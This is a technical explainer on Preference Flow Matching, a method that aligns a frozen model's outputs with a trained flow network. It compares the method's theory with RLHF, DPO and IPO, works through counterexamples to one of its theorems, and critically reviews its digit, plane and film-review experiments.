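# Preference Flow Matching: aligning outputs without fine-tuning the base model

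## How Preference Flow Matching works

Preference Flow Matching (PFM) moves a generative model's outputs toward what people prefer while leaving the model itself frozen. It trains a small second network that takes each finished output and shifts it from the region people tend to reject toward the region they tend to prefer. Kim, Lee and four colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, introduced the method in *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching*, which they released in May 2024 and presented that December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

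Preference Flow Matching is designed to align models whose weights the user can't access. Many models are available only through a paid interface, where customers send prompts and receive outputs. Kim and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example. The usual ways of fitting a model to human preferences all change its weights, so these customers can't use them. Kim and colleagues add that fine-tuning a large model is expensive even for those who have the weights.

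### Preference pairs, RLHF and DPO

PFM starts from the same data as competing methods. A reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces two outputs for an input $x$, and a person, or a program used in place of one, marks the better output. The resulting preference pair consists of the input $x$, the preferred output $y^+$ and the rejected output $y^-$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first turns these comparisons into scores. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

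$$P(y^+ > y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time, and a lead of two points wins about 88% of the time. RLHF fits a reward network to the pairs under this assumption. It then trains the language model (or image model, or robot controller) to score well on that network, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

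$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model near outputs on which the reward network is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

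Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), gets rid of the reward network. For any reward function, the objective above has a known solution: take each output's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the solution:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

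The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both outputs of a pair. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO can therefore train the model $\pi_\theta$ directly on the pairs, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

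DPO still uses a reward, but it is an implicit one computed from the model's own probabilities, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The KL penalty is also implicit, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it enters the loss through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, but a customer without access to the model's weights can't use it, because it updates the model's parameters and needs the probability that the model assigns to each output to do so.

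### Flow matching from scratch

PFM borrows its machinery from a technique for generating images. Think of an output as a point in a space with many coordinates, such as the pixel values of a picture or the motor commands of a robot. A vector field $v(t,y)$ gives a velocity, meaning a direction and a speed, for every point $y$ and every time $t$ between 0 and 1. A point released into the field at $t=0$ follows the differential equation

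$$\frac{dy}{dt} = v(t,y)$$

until $t=1$. A computer solves this approximately by looking up the velocity, taking a short step, and looking it up again. If one releases a whole cloud of points with distribution $p_0$, the cloud changes shape on the way and arrives with some other distribution. Flow matching is a way to train a network $v_\theta$ so that the cloud arrives with a chosen distribution $p_1$.

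Nobody knows the right velocity field in advance, so the network can't be trained on it directly. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) builds the field from single examples instead. In the simplest version, a straight line connects a starting point to a data point. A point that travels this line at constant speed in one unit of time has a velocity equal to the end minus the start. The network learns to predict that velocity from the current position and time, using squared error as the loss.

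Many such lines pass close to the same place in different directions, but the network can output only one velocity there. The average velocity minimizes the squared error. Lipman and colleagues proved that the resulting field of averages carries $p_0$ to $p_1$. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) offers an intuition for a closely related construction. At any moment, the averaged field moves the same net amount of probability through any small region as the individual lines do, so the distribution as a whole evolves identically even though individual points take different routes.

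Training is then ordinary regression. As Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) stress in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, it never requires solving the differential equation. One solves the equation only when using the trained network. The lines need not be straight, but Lipman and colleagues found that straight lines made training and generation faster than the curved paths of diffusion models, which can overshoot the target and double back.

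Lipman and colleagues started from Gaussian noise, which suits generating images from scratch, and their formulas used the noise's known density. In *Improving and Generalizing Flow-Based Generative Models with Minibatch Optimal Transport*, Tong, Fatras and colleagues (2023) defined each path by both of its endpoints instead of by the data point alone. This method needs samples from the starting distribution but no formula for its density, so flows can start from any collection of examples. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained a flow that turns photographs of human faces into cat faces.

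### The PFM algorithm

PFM takes the rejected outputs as the start and the preferred outputs as the destination. To say exactly what these two distributions are, let $w(y)$ be the win probability of an output: the chance that a labeller prefers it to a fresh random output of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same input. Then

$$p_1(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, w(y), \qquad p_0(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\big(1-w(y)\big)$$

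If every comparison has one winner and one loser, the missing constant is 2 in both formulas. An output that wins 90% of its comparisons is then 1.8 times as common among the preferred outputs as among the reference model's outputs, and 0.2 times as common among the rejected ones. The formulas contain no reward and don't require the win probabilities to come from a Bradley-Terry model.

Training repeats five steps until the network stops improving:

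1. Draw a preference pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ from the data.
2. Compute the target velocity, $y^+ - y^-$.
3. Draw a time $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
4. Take a point $y$ near $t\,y^+ + (1-t)\,y^-$, by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to that position on the line.
5. Adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error between its prediction at $y$ and the target.

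In one formula, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(t, y \mid x) - (y^+ - y^-) \big\|^2$$

The noise in step 4 is a minor part of the method. Tong and colleagues showed that, for the same kind of path, it blurs the start and end distributions by $\sigma$. Nahim and colleagues omit it when they restate PFM.

For example, if a pair has $y^- = (0,0)$ and $y^+ = (2,1)$ and the random time is $t = 0.25$, the point without noise is $0.25 \cdot (2,1) + 0.75 \cdot (0,0) = (0.5,\, 0.25)$ and the target velocity is $(2,1)$. If the network currently predicts $(1,1)$ there, the squared error is 1, and the update moves the prediction slightly toward $(2,1)$. If the random time were $t = 0.75$, the point would be $(1.5,\, 0.75)$ but the target would still be $(2,1)$, because the path is a straight line traveled at constant speed.

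Using the trained network takes three steps:

1. Sample an output $y$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the input $x$.
2. Solve $dy/dt = v_\theta(t, y \mid x)$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$, with $y$ as the starting point.
3. Return the end point.

If the network had learned only the pair above, a solver taking four equal steps from $(0,0)$ would pass through $(0.5, 0.25)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.75)$ and stop at $(2,1)$. With real data, the velocity changes along the way because the network has averaged over many pairs. In use, the solver also starts from a fresh output of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rather than a draw from $p_0$, because that output has not been labeled yet.

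### Why an output need not reach its partner

Where training lines cross, the network learns to predict the average of their velocities. Suppose outputs are single numbers, and the data contain two pairs for the same input. In one pair $+1$ won and $-1$ lost, and in the other the preference is reversed. The two training lines have velocities $+2$ and $-2$, and they cross at position 0 when $t = 0.5$. The network's inputs there are identical for both lines, so its best prediction is the average velocity, 0.

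For this example one can write down the whole field that a perfectly trained network would learn:

$$v(t,y) = 2\tanh\!\left(\frac{(2t-1)\,y}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This field pushes points toward 0 until $t=1/2$, then pushes them away with mirrored strength. A point that starts at $-1$ moves toward the middle, slows down, turns around and is back at $-1$ when $t=1$. The point that starts at $+1$ likewise returns to $+1$. Each training pair links a point to the opposite value, but the flow returns both outputs to where they started. The distributions still match perfectly, with half the outputs at each value before and after.

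That outcome is sensible here, since the two labels contradict each other and give no reason to prefer either value. But the flow also loses the pairing in other cases where training lines cross. Paths that follow a well-behaved differential equation cannot cross, so the flow reconnects the lines where they meet (Liu and colleagues call this rewiring). *Augmented Bridge Matching* (De Bortoli, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in two dimensions with four clusters of points. Its training data pair the lower left cluster with the upper right one, and the upper left with the lower right. Ordinary training loses this pairing. Giving the network the starting point as an additional input restores it, because the network can then distinguish two points that meet midway. PFM's network receives the time, the current position and $x$, but not the starting point, so it cannot preserve the pairing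 this way.

How much this matters depends on what the pairs mean. Restoring damaged photographs requires the pairing, because the clean picture must show the same scene as the damaged one. In PFM, the two members of a pair are separate attempts at the same request, and $y^+$ is not a corrected copy of $y^-$. For example, $y^-$ may be a film review criticizing the acting, and $y^+$ a review praising the music. So even a flow that mapped every $y^-$ to its paired $y^+$ would not preserve the output's content. Apart from the conditioning on $x$, nothing in the loss makes the end point resemble the original output.

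PFM has one weaker restraint, which should limit how far it moves outputs on average. Liu and colleagues proved that an exactly trained flow of this type, started from its training distribution, moves points no farther on average than the distance between the paired examples. In PFM, those pairs are the losing and winning outputs. But two outputs with nearby coordinates can still differ in a fact or a name that the user cared about.

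### Two kinds of iteration

One pass through the flow targets $p_1$, which still contains mediocre outputs that were preferred only because they were compared with worse ones. Kim and colleagues describe two ways to improve on a single pass. They call both "iterative", although the two methods do different things and require different amounts of resources.

Retrained iteration collects new data. One generates outputs with the reference model and the first flow, has labellers compare these improved outputs with each other, and trains a new flow on the new pairs. Let $q_n$ be the preferred distribution after round $n$, so that $q_0$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $q_1$ is the $p_1$ defined earlier. Each round gives

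$$q_n(y|x) \propto w_{n-1}(y)\, q_{n-1}(y|x)$$

Here $w_{n-1}(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random output drawn from $q_{n-1}$, so the competition typically gets harder with each round. Each round concentrates the distribution further on outputs that win often. The reference model never changes, but every round requires a new set of labels.

Repeated application needs no new data. One feeds the end point of the flow back in at $t=0$ as if it were a new output and solves the same equation again, perhaps five times. This takes very little computation but has less theoretical support. The network was trained to start from rejected outputs, but on the second pass it starts from outputs that already resemble preferred ones. Neither the formula above nor the convergence theorem that Kim and colleagues prove for retrained iteration covers this case.

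### What access PFM needs

Cedric (2025), a researcher at the quantitative finance firm G-Research, writes in *NeurIPS paper reviews 2024 #7* that the method requires black-box access to the model and some way of telling which of two samples is preferred. Training uses both. After training, the preference labels are no longer needed, and each request takes one ordinary sample from the model plus several evaluations of the small network, which the customer can run on their own machine. The method never requires the model's weights, internal activations or output probabilities.

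The outputs must be points that a flow can move continuously. Images and motor commands already are, but text needs an autoencoder, a network that converts it into a list of numbers and back. A flow is also specific to the model whose outputs supplied its preference pairs. If a provider replaces that model without notice, the old pairs don't represent the new model's outputs, and the customer may have to collect new pairs.

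## What the mathematics shows about reward overfitting

Kim and colleagues claim that PFM is robust to reward overfitting, in which a model follows an explicit or implicit reward that has become extreme or wrong where preference data are scarce. They take their diagnosis of RLHF and DPO from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). They prove that the preferred distribution $p_1$ solves a similar problem without the same weakness.

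### How the KL penalty stops binding

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues rewrote the goal of RLHF and DPO in terms of preference probabilities. Where the Bradley-Terry model holds, both methods have the same ideal solution as this problem (leaving out the input $x$):

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{P(y>y')}{1-P(y>y')}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

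The expression in brackets is the logit of the preference probability. It is 0 when $y$ wins half the time, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. The KL penalty stays finite even for a model that always produces one output $y$, where it equals $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. So if one output always beats another, the best solution gives the losing output probability zero, however large $\beta$ is.

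Small samples of preferences are often unanimous even though true preferences rarely are. If people prefer one output 80% of the time, three labels all favor it with probability 0.51, and the estimated preference is then 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect with three possible outputs and a dataset that compared each pair once, with consistent results. DPO learned to always produce the top output at every value of $\beta$ they tried. They add that an output with no wins in the data gets probability zero, and such outputs are common when there are many possible outputs and few labels.

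This argument is stronger against DPO than against RLHF in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that a separately trained reward network doesn't reach the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous labels exactly, partly because developers regularize it. The underfitted rewards keep the final model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward network. Consistent with this, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) reports that training a DPO-style model to match a family of explicit reward models made it more robust to shifts in the preference data. Kim and colleagues treat RLHF and DPO as having the same failure, which is true of the ideal solutions but less so of the trained models.

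Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also proposed a fix, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logit with the preference probability itself. Averaged over opponents from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that is the win probability $w(y)$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, the solution can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. DPO and IPO also differ in training. Let $h$ be the log of the factor by which the model has raised the odds of $y^+$ over $y^-$, relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO's loss keeps falling however large $h$ gets. IPO's loss is proportional to $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so training stops raising $h$ once it reaches $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$.

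So removing the infinite term doesn't require a flow. PFM's advantage over IPO is that it works without access to the model's weights. A bounded objective also doesn't fully prevent over-optimization, which *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines in both IPO and DPO.

### PFM aims for the better of two samples

Theorem 4.1 of Kim and colleagues characterizes the preferred distribution:

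$$p_1 = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log w(y)] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The proof is short. Write $p_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,w/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w(y)] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] = \log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_1)$$

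The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = p_1$, so $p_1$ is the unique maximizer.

The same three steps would work for any positive weighting in place of $w(y)$, including one with terrible properties, so the theorem alone doesn't establish robustness. PFM's particular weighting helps because a win probability can't exceed 1, so $\log w(y)$ can't exceed 0, and an output that always wins has a finite advantage.

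Since two independent outputs of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are equally likely to win, $Z = 1/2$, and the earlier definitions of $p_1$ and $p_0$ become

$$p_1(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y), \qquad p_0(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1-w(y)\big)$$

The first formula gives the distribution that results from sampling the reference model twice and keeping the output the labeller prefers. A round of PFM aims at this distribution, which at most doubles the probability of any output. In RLHF, by contrast, the reward enters through the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, so at $\beta=1$ a reward that is 10 points too high multiplies an output's weight by about 22,000.

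Suppose the only outputs are A and B, and the reference model produces A 10% of the time. The table gives the probability of A under each method's ideal solution, first when people prefer A 80% of the time and then when the labels in the data are unanimous. The figures follow from the formulas above, with an output given a 50% chance of winning when compared with itself.

| Ideal solution | A beats B 80% of the time | A always beats B |
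|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO, $\beta=1$ | 0.31 | 1 |
| RLHF and DPO, $\beta=10$ | 0.11 | 1 |
| IPO, $\beta=1$ | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| IPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| PFM | 0.15 | 0.19 |

If the true preference for A is 80% and a few labels happen to agree, RLHF and DPO switch to producing A every time, while PFM's target for A moves from 0.15 to 0.19. But the target in the right-hand column is also 0.19 when A really is always better, so PFM still aims to produce B 81% of the time, because the bound that protects it from bad labels also limits what it can gain from good ones.

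Kim and colleagues concede that their objective is less flexible because the KL penalty has a fixed weight of $\beta = 1$. This weight can be compared to best-of-$n$ sampling, where a user draws $n$ outputs and keeps the best. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, for a labeller who ranks outputs without error or ties, best-of-$n$ sampling multiplies an output's probability density by $n\,w(y)^{n-1}$, which is PFM's formula when $n=2$. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) likewise shows that weighting outputs by $w(y)^\lambda$ is the same as taking the best of $\lambda+1$. A penalty of weight $\beta$ in Theorem 4.1 would give $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so $\beta = 1/3$ would correspond to the best of four, but PFM has no setting for changing $\beta$.

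There is also a ceiling on how often the target distribution can beat the reference model. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the best of $n$ samples wins at most $n/(n+1)$ of its comparisons with a fresh sample, which is two thirds for $n=2$. For PFM, the two-thirds ceiling holds even if the labeller is noisy or inconsistent. If we draw three outputs from the reference model and compare each pair once, at most one output can win both of its comparisons, so each has at most a one-in-three chance of doing so. The winner of the first pair beats the third output only if one of the first two wins both of its comparisons, which has probability at most 2/3.

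### A network trained on few pairs

Theorem 4.1 concerns the exact $p_1$, but a real flow learns from a finite list of pairs. For most kinds of output, such as images, nearly every output in that list appears only once. The data then record which output won each comparison, but not how likely it was to win, so an output that won one comparison by luck looks the same as one that would beat almost anything.

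Fitting such data perfectly would be a failure because, as *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (2026) points out, the field with the lowest possible loss on a finite dataset carries samples onto the training examples. Researchers often say trained flows still produce new outputs because of the network's limits, early stopping and approximate solving of the differential equation. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) measured how far trained networks fall short of that optimal field. Good behavior therefore depends on the network not fully achieving its training goal, a condition that Kim and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover.

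Those two papers study generation in general. In *Gradient Variance Reveals Failure Modes in Flow-Based Generative Models*, Reu, Dromigny and colleagues (2025) examined data closer in form to PFM's, where each starting point has one fixed partner. They proved that, without noise, a field exists that reproduces every training pair, even when the lines between pairs cross. With finitely many pairs, training almost never samples the exact point and time of a crossing, so the network does not have to average there. The solver also moves in discrete steps and can jump over the crossing. In their experiments on photographs of faces, flows trained without noise memorized the pairs, and adding a little noise restored generalization.

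With few preference pairs, the Gaussian noise in PFM's training may therefore be what keeps the flow from copying the preferred samples. The amount of noise needed depends on the data, and neither of Kim and colleagues' theorems gives a value.

A flow that memorized its training data would still send the outputs in that data to ones that someone preferred. It would reproduce labelling errors and lose variety, but this is a milder failure than following a reward that grows without bound. The flow is less predictable on a new output far from every line joining a training pair. The loss does not constrain the velocity there, so the network extrapolates, much as a reward network does.

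### Starting from the wrong distribution

Even a perfectly trained flow has a second problem, because the user doesn't start it from $p_0$. Adding the two formulas for $p_1$ and $p_0$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \tfrac12\,p_0 + \tfrac12\,p_1$$

Half of the outputs that enter the flow are therefore distributed like losers, as in training, and the other half like winners. The flow carries the first half to $p_1$. It also moves the second half, so the combined result follows $p_1$ only if the flow leaves $p_1$ unchanged.

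Kim and colleagues discuss this mismatch and argue that PFM still produces outputs distributed as $p_1$ if preferences aren't deterministic. Their condition is that every output possible under $p_0$ is also possible under $p_1$. This only ensures that training could have included any given starting point. The distribution of the results depends on how often the user starts from each point, which the condition doesn't determine.

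A one-dimensional example makes the gap visible. Let the reference model's outputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let people always prefer the higher number. Then $w(y) = y$, so $p_1$ has density $2y$ and $p_0$ has density $2(1-y)$. Both cover the whole interval. A flow on a line can't change the order of points, so it must take each quantile of $p_0$ to the same quantile of $p_1$, which gives the map

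$$T(y) = \sqrt{1-(1-y)^2}$$

This map turns draws from $p_0$ into $p_1$, whose mean is 0.67. It turns the reference model's outputs into a distribution with mean 0.79. The flow overshoots because it raises outputs that were already good as if they were less preferred ones.

Here the overshoot improves the results, since the labels are right. But it also breaks the bound from the previous section. Outputs above 0.99 make up 1% of the reference model's outputs and 2% of $p_1$, yet they make up 14% of what the flow returns. In general, an exact flow that starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has density

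$$\frac{p_1(T(y))}{2\,\big(1-w(y)\big)}$$

at the end point $T(y)$. The denominator is small whenever the starting output was a likely winner. Noisy preferences soften the effect without removing it. If the labeller in this example picks the lower number 10% of the time, the target density near 1 is 1.8 times that of the reference model, and the flow delivers 9 times. So the claim that one round at most doubles an output's probability is true of the distribution that PFM aims for, and can be false of its actual outputs.

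### What retrained iteration converges to

Kim and colleagues use retrained iteration to address the weakness of a single round. Each round multiplies the current distribution by twice the current win probability. In the example where A always beats B, exact rounds would raise the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.19, 0.34, 0.57, 0.81 and 0.97. A single round can at most double an output's probability, but $n$ rounds can multiply it by up to $2^n$, so each added round weakens the protection against overfitting. Fresh labels in each round can correct an unlucky comparison from an earlier one, but if the labellers share a bias, every round amplifies it.

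According to Theorem 4.2 of Kim and colleagues, the process converges to the uniform distribution over the outputs with the highest win probability against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their update rule contradicts this in two ways.

Suppose three outputs A, B and C have reference probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. A and B are tied, and each beats C 90% of the time. A and B then have the same win probability in every round (0.54 in the first), so each round multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A stays twice as common as B while C disappears. The probabilities of A and B converge to 2/3 and 1/3, but the theorem predicts 1/2 for each.

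Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, obtained the correct limit for a closely related process. They studied models retrained on their own outputs after users have picked a favorite from each group of $K$, as happens when people keep one of four images from an image generator. With $K=2$ and Bradley-Terry preferences, their update is the same as PFM's. They proved that if the starting model has some probability of producing top-reward outputs, the process converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 in the example. The limit therefore preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among the top-reward outputs, and it is uniform only if the model started out uniform on them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative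 Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that for fixed preferences this update leaves any distribution over equally rewarded outputs unchanged, so the limit depends on the starting model.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that running such a process for long can skew a model's outputs. They repeatedly retrained a flow-based image model on pictures selected by how confident a classifier was about their content. The selection was designed to favor no class, but the shares of the ten classes became increasingly uneven. Mixing real images into each round kept the shares roughly even. PFM's update has nothing comparable to pull later rounds back toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

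The other contradiction is more serious, because the wrong output can win. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and B beats A 70% of the time. The win probabilities against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C, so by Theorem 4.2 the process should end with A alone. The update rule gives this instead:

| Round | A | B | C |
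|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

A does well at first because it is good at beating C, which is common. As C becomes rare, A is compared with B more often and loses, so B takes over. The theorem doesn't predict B, though B may well seem the better answer because it beats both of the others.

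The proof wrongly ranks outputs in every round by how often they beat outputs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even though they compete against a different distribution after the first round. It also assumes that one draw from the limiting distribution beats another with probability 1, but this probability is 1/2 because both draws come from the same distribution.

This reversal can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because an output with a higher reward has a higher win probability against any mix of opponents, so the ranking never changes between rounds. The preferences in the example violate the model. If B beats A 70% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, B would have to beat C about 95% of the time, not 60%. Kim and colleagues present not needing the Bradley-Terry assumption as an advantage of PFM over RLHF and DPO. A single round doesn't need the assumption, but without it retrained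 iteration can favor a different output from the one given by Theorem 4.2.

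## What the authors' experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested PFM on points in a plane, handwritten digits, film reviews and simulated robots. Each experiment took a few hours on one graphics card. The preferences came from classifiers or from reward functions that the researchers already knew, not from people labelling the outputs. In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, they named this as a limitation and left human preferences to future work.

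Labelling outputs with programs makes the results easy to score but also makes the tests easier. A program that ranks outputs by a single score never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so the experiments don't test PFM on preferences without a consistent ranking. In the review and robot experiments, the program also picked the higher-scoring output every time, so the labels always agreed with the score used to judge the results.

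### Points in a plane

The smallest experiment is the most direct test of reward overfitting. The outputs are points in two dimensions, and the true reward has eight bell-shaped peaks. Kim and colleagues drew pairs of points from a simple reference model, labelled them using the true reward, and applied RLHF, DPO and PFM to the labelled pairs.

RLHF's reward network learned wrong values in regions where the reference model had produced no points, and the trained model moved its outputs into those regions despite a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. DPO also failed to learn the correct preference. PFM's outputs closely resembled the preferred samples in the data, and five rounds of iteration, with retraining each round, improved the match with the true reward.

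Kim and colleagues present these results as plots, without scores, and show RLHF and DPO at only one value of $\beta$. A stronger penalty might have kept both methods closer to the data. The experiment also barely tests the flow far from the data, where it is least predictable, because the starting points come from the same reference model that supplied the training pairs.

### Handwritten digits

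For the second experiment, Kim and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The reference model, a 2015 type of image generator called a DCGAN, drew a requested digit. A small classifier called LeNet estimated the probability that each image showed the right digit. This probability determined which image in a pair was preferred and also served as the final score.

| Images | Average score |
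|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.839 |
| Rejected images in the pairs | 0.395 |
| Preferred images in the pairs | 0.998 |
| DPO | 0.894 |
| DPO with a very small $\beta$ | 0.540 |
| RLHF | 0.917 |
| PFM, one pass | 0.984 |
| PFM, two retrained iterations | 0.9996 |

RLHF closed about half of the gap between the reference model and a perfect score, and one pass of PFM closed 90% of it. This is PFM's clearest win over RLHF and DPO. DPO with a very small $\beta$ did worse than no training, which fits the theory that a weak KL penalty lets the model move far from its starting point.

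However, the comparison with DPO is hard to interpret. DPO needs output probabilities, but a DCGAN turns random noise into an image without computing a probability for it. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they adapted DPO to this generator, so DPO's low score may partly reflect the adaptation.

The averages in the table also don't fit the description of the data. If both images in each pair are random outputs of the reference model, the rejected and preferred images together should have the same average as the model's outputs, 0.839, but their midpoint is 0.696. Either the researchers selected the pairs, or they calculated the averages from few images. If they selected pairs with a large contrast, the flow had a better target than the $p_1$ of Theorem 4.1.

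The same classifier, LeNet, labelled the training data and judged the results, so an image could score higher by matching LeNet's biases rather than by becoming more legible. The score also does not measure variety, since a flow that drew the same well-formed 7 every time would score close to 1. Kim and colleagues show sample images and describe PFM's as better in quality, but they report no separate measure of quality or variety.

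### Film reviews

A flow moves points with a fixed number of coordinates, but texts vary in length, so PFM needs an extra step to handle text. In the May 2024 version, Kim and colleagues wrote that PFM "cannot be directly applied" to language for this reason. For this step, the final version uses an autoencoder from a family of models that developer Linus Lee describes in *Bottleneck T5*.

The reference model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on film reviews from the website IMDB. PFM improves one of its reviews in three steps:

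1. The encoder turns the review into 1,024 numbers.
2. The flow moves those numbers toward the region of positive reviews.
3. The decoder writes a new review from the result.

For repeated application, Kim and colleagues ran the second step five times before decoding. They used the same flow network design as for digits, arranging the 1,024 numbers in a 32-by-32 grid like the pixels of an image.

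The experiment paired random reviews from the IMDB collection, and a sentiment classifier marked the more positive review in each pair as preferred. This departs from the procedure of collecting pairs from the model one wants to improve, here GPT-2, although GPT-2's reviews were probably similar because it had learned from the same collection. Two random reviews also usually concern different films, so the training data doesn't teach the flow to keep the film, the plot or the reviewer's specific points while changing the sentiment.

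Kim and colleagues compared PFM with RLHF, which used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They also attached the flow, without retraining it, to the RLHF-trained model. The table gives the classifier's average raw score on 100 reviews. These scores are not probabilities, so they can be negative.

| Model that wrote the review | No flow | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.36 | 0.64 | 2.75 |
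| GPT-2 after RLHF | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.79 |

One pass of PFM raised GPT-2's score by a point but left it far below RLHF's. PFM beat RLHF only with five passes. Kim and colleagues say that repeated application worked best on this task, but they give no scores for retrained iteration. Theorem 4.2 covers only retrained iteration, so the best text result has no theoretical guarantee.

The two models' scores start 2.38 apart but differ by only 0.04 after five passes. The classifier's scale may have little room above the scores both models reached, or repeated passes may push all reviews into the same small region of very positive text, regardless of their original content. Measuring how much of that content survived would distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues report no such measurement, nor any of fluency.

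They also asked GPT-4 to compare reviews from different models, using 100 test samples. One pass of PFM beat RLHF only 2% of the time, and five passes beat it 85% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The prompt asked only which review had the more positive sentiment. GPT-4 was therefore judging the same quantity that the classifier had already measured, and a more positive but incoherent review could beat a thoughtful, favorable one.

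Some of GPT-4's other verdicts look too good. One pass of PFM beat the reference model 100% of the time, but the distribution PFM aims for can win at most two thirds of its comparisons with fresh reference outputs. Adding one pass to the RLHF-trained model raised the average score by only 0.16, yet the win rate was 99%. GPT-4 probably compared each review with the flow's rewrite of that same review, so a small but consistent increase in positivity would win nearly every comparison. If so, the 100% figure shows that the flow almost always makes a review more positive, but not by how much.

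Kim and colleagues took the set-up for this task from the DPO paper but did not run DPO on it. They still describe PFM as performing better than approaches such as RLHF and DPO while training only 1.2% as many parameters. On text, the performance claim holds only against RLHF and only after five passes.

The 1.2% figure compares the flow's 1.5 million parameters with GPT-2's 124 million. It is a fair count of what each method had to train, but it leaves out the autoencoder that PFM also needs to run on text here. Lee lists the autoencoder at 770 million parameters, about six times the size of GPT-2. It would be much smaller relative to a large commercial model, but that model's longer and more varied answers would also be harder for it to encode.

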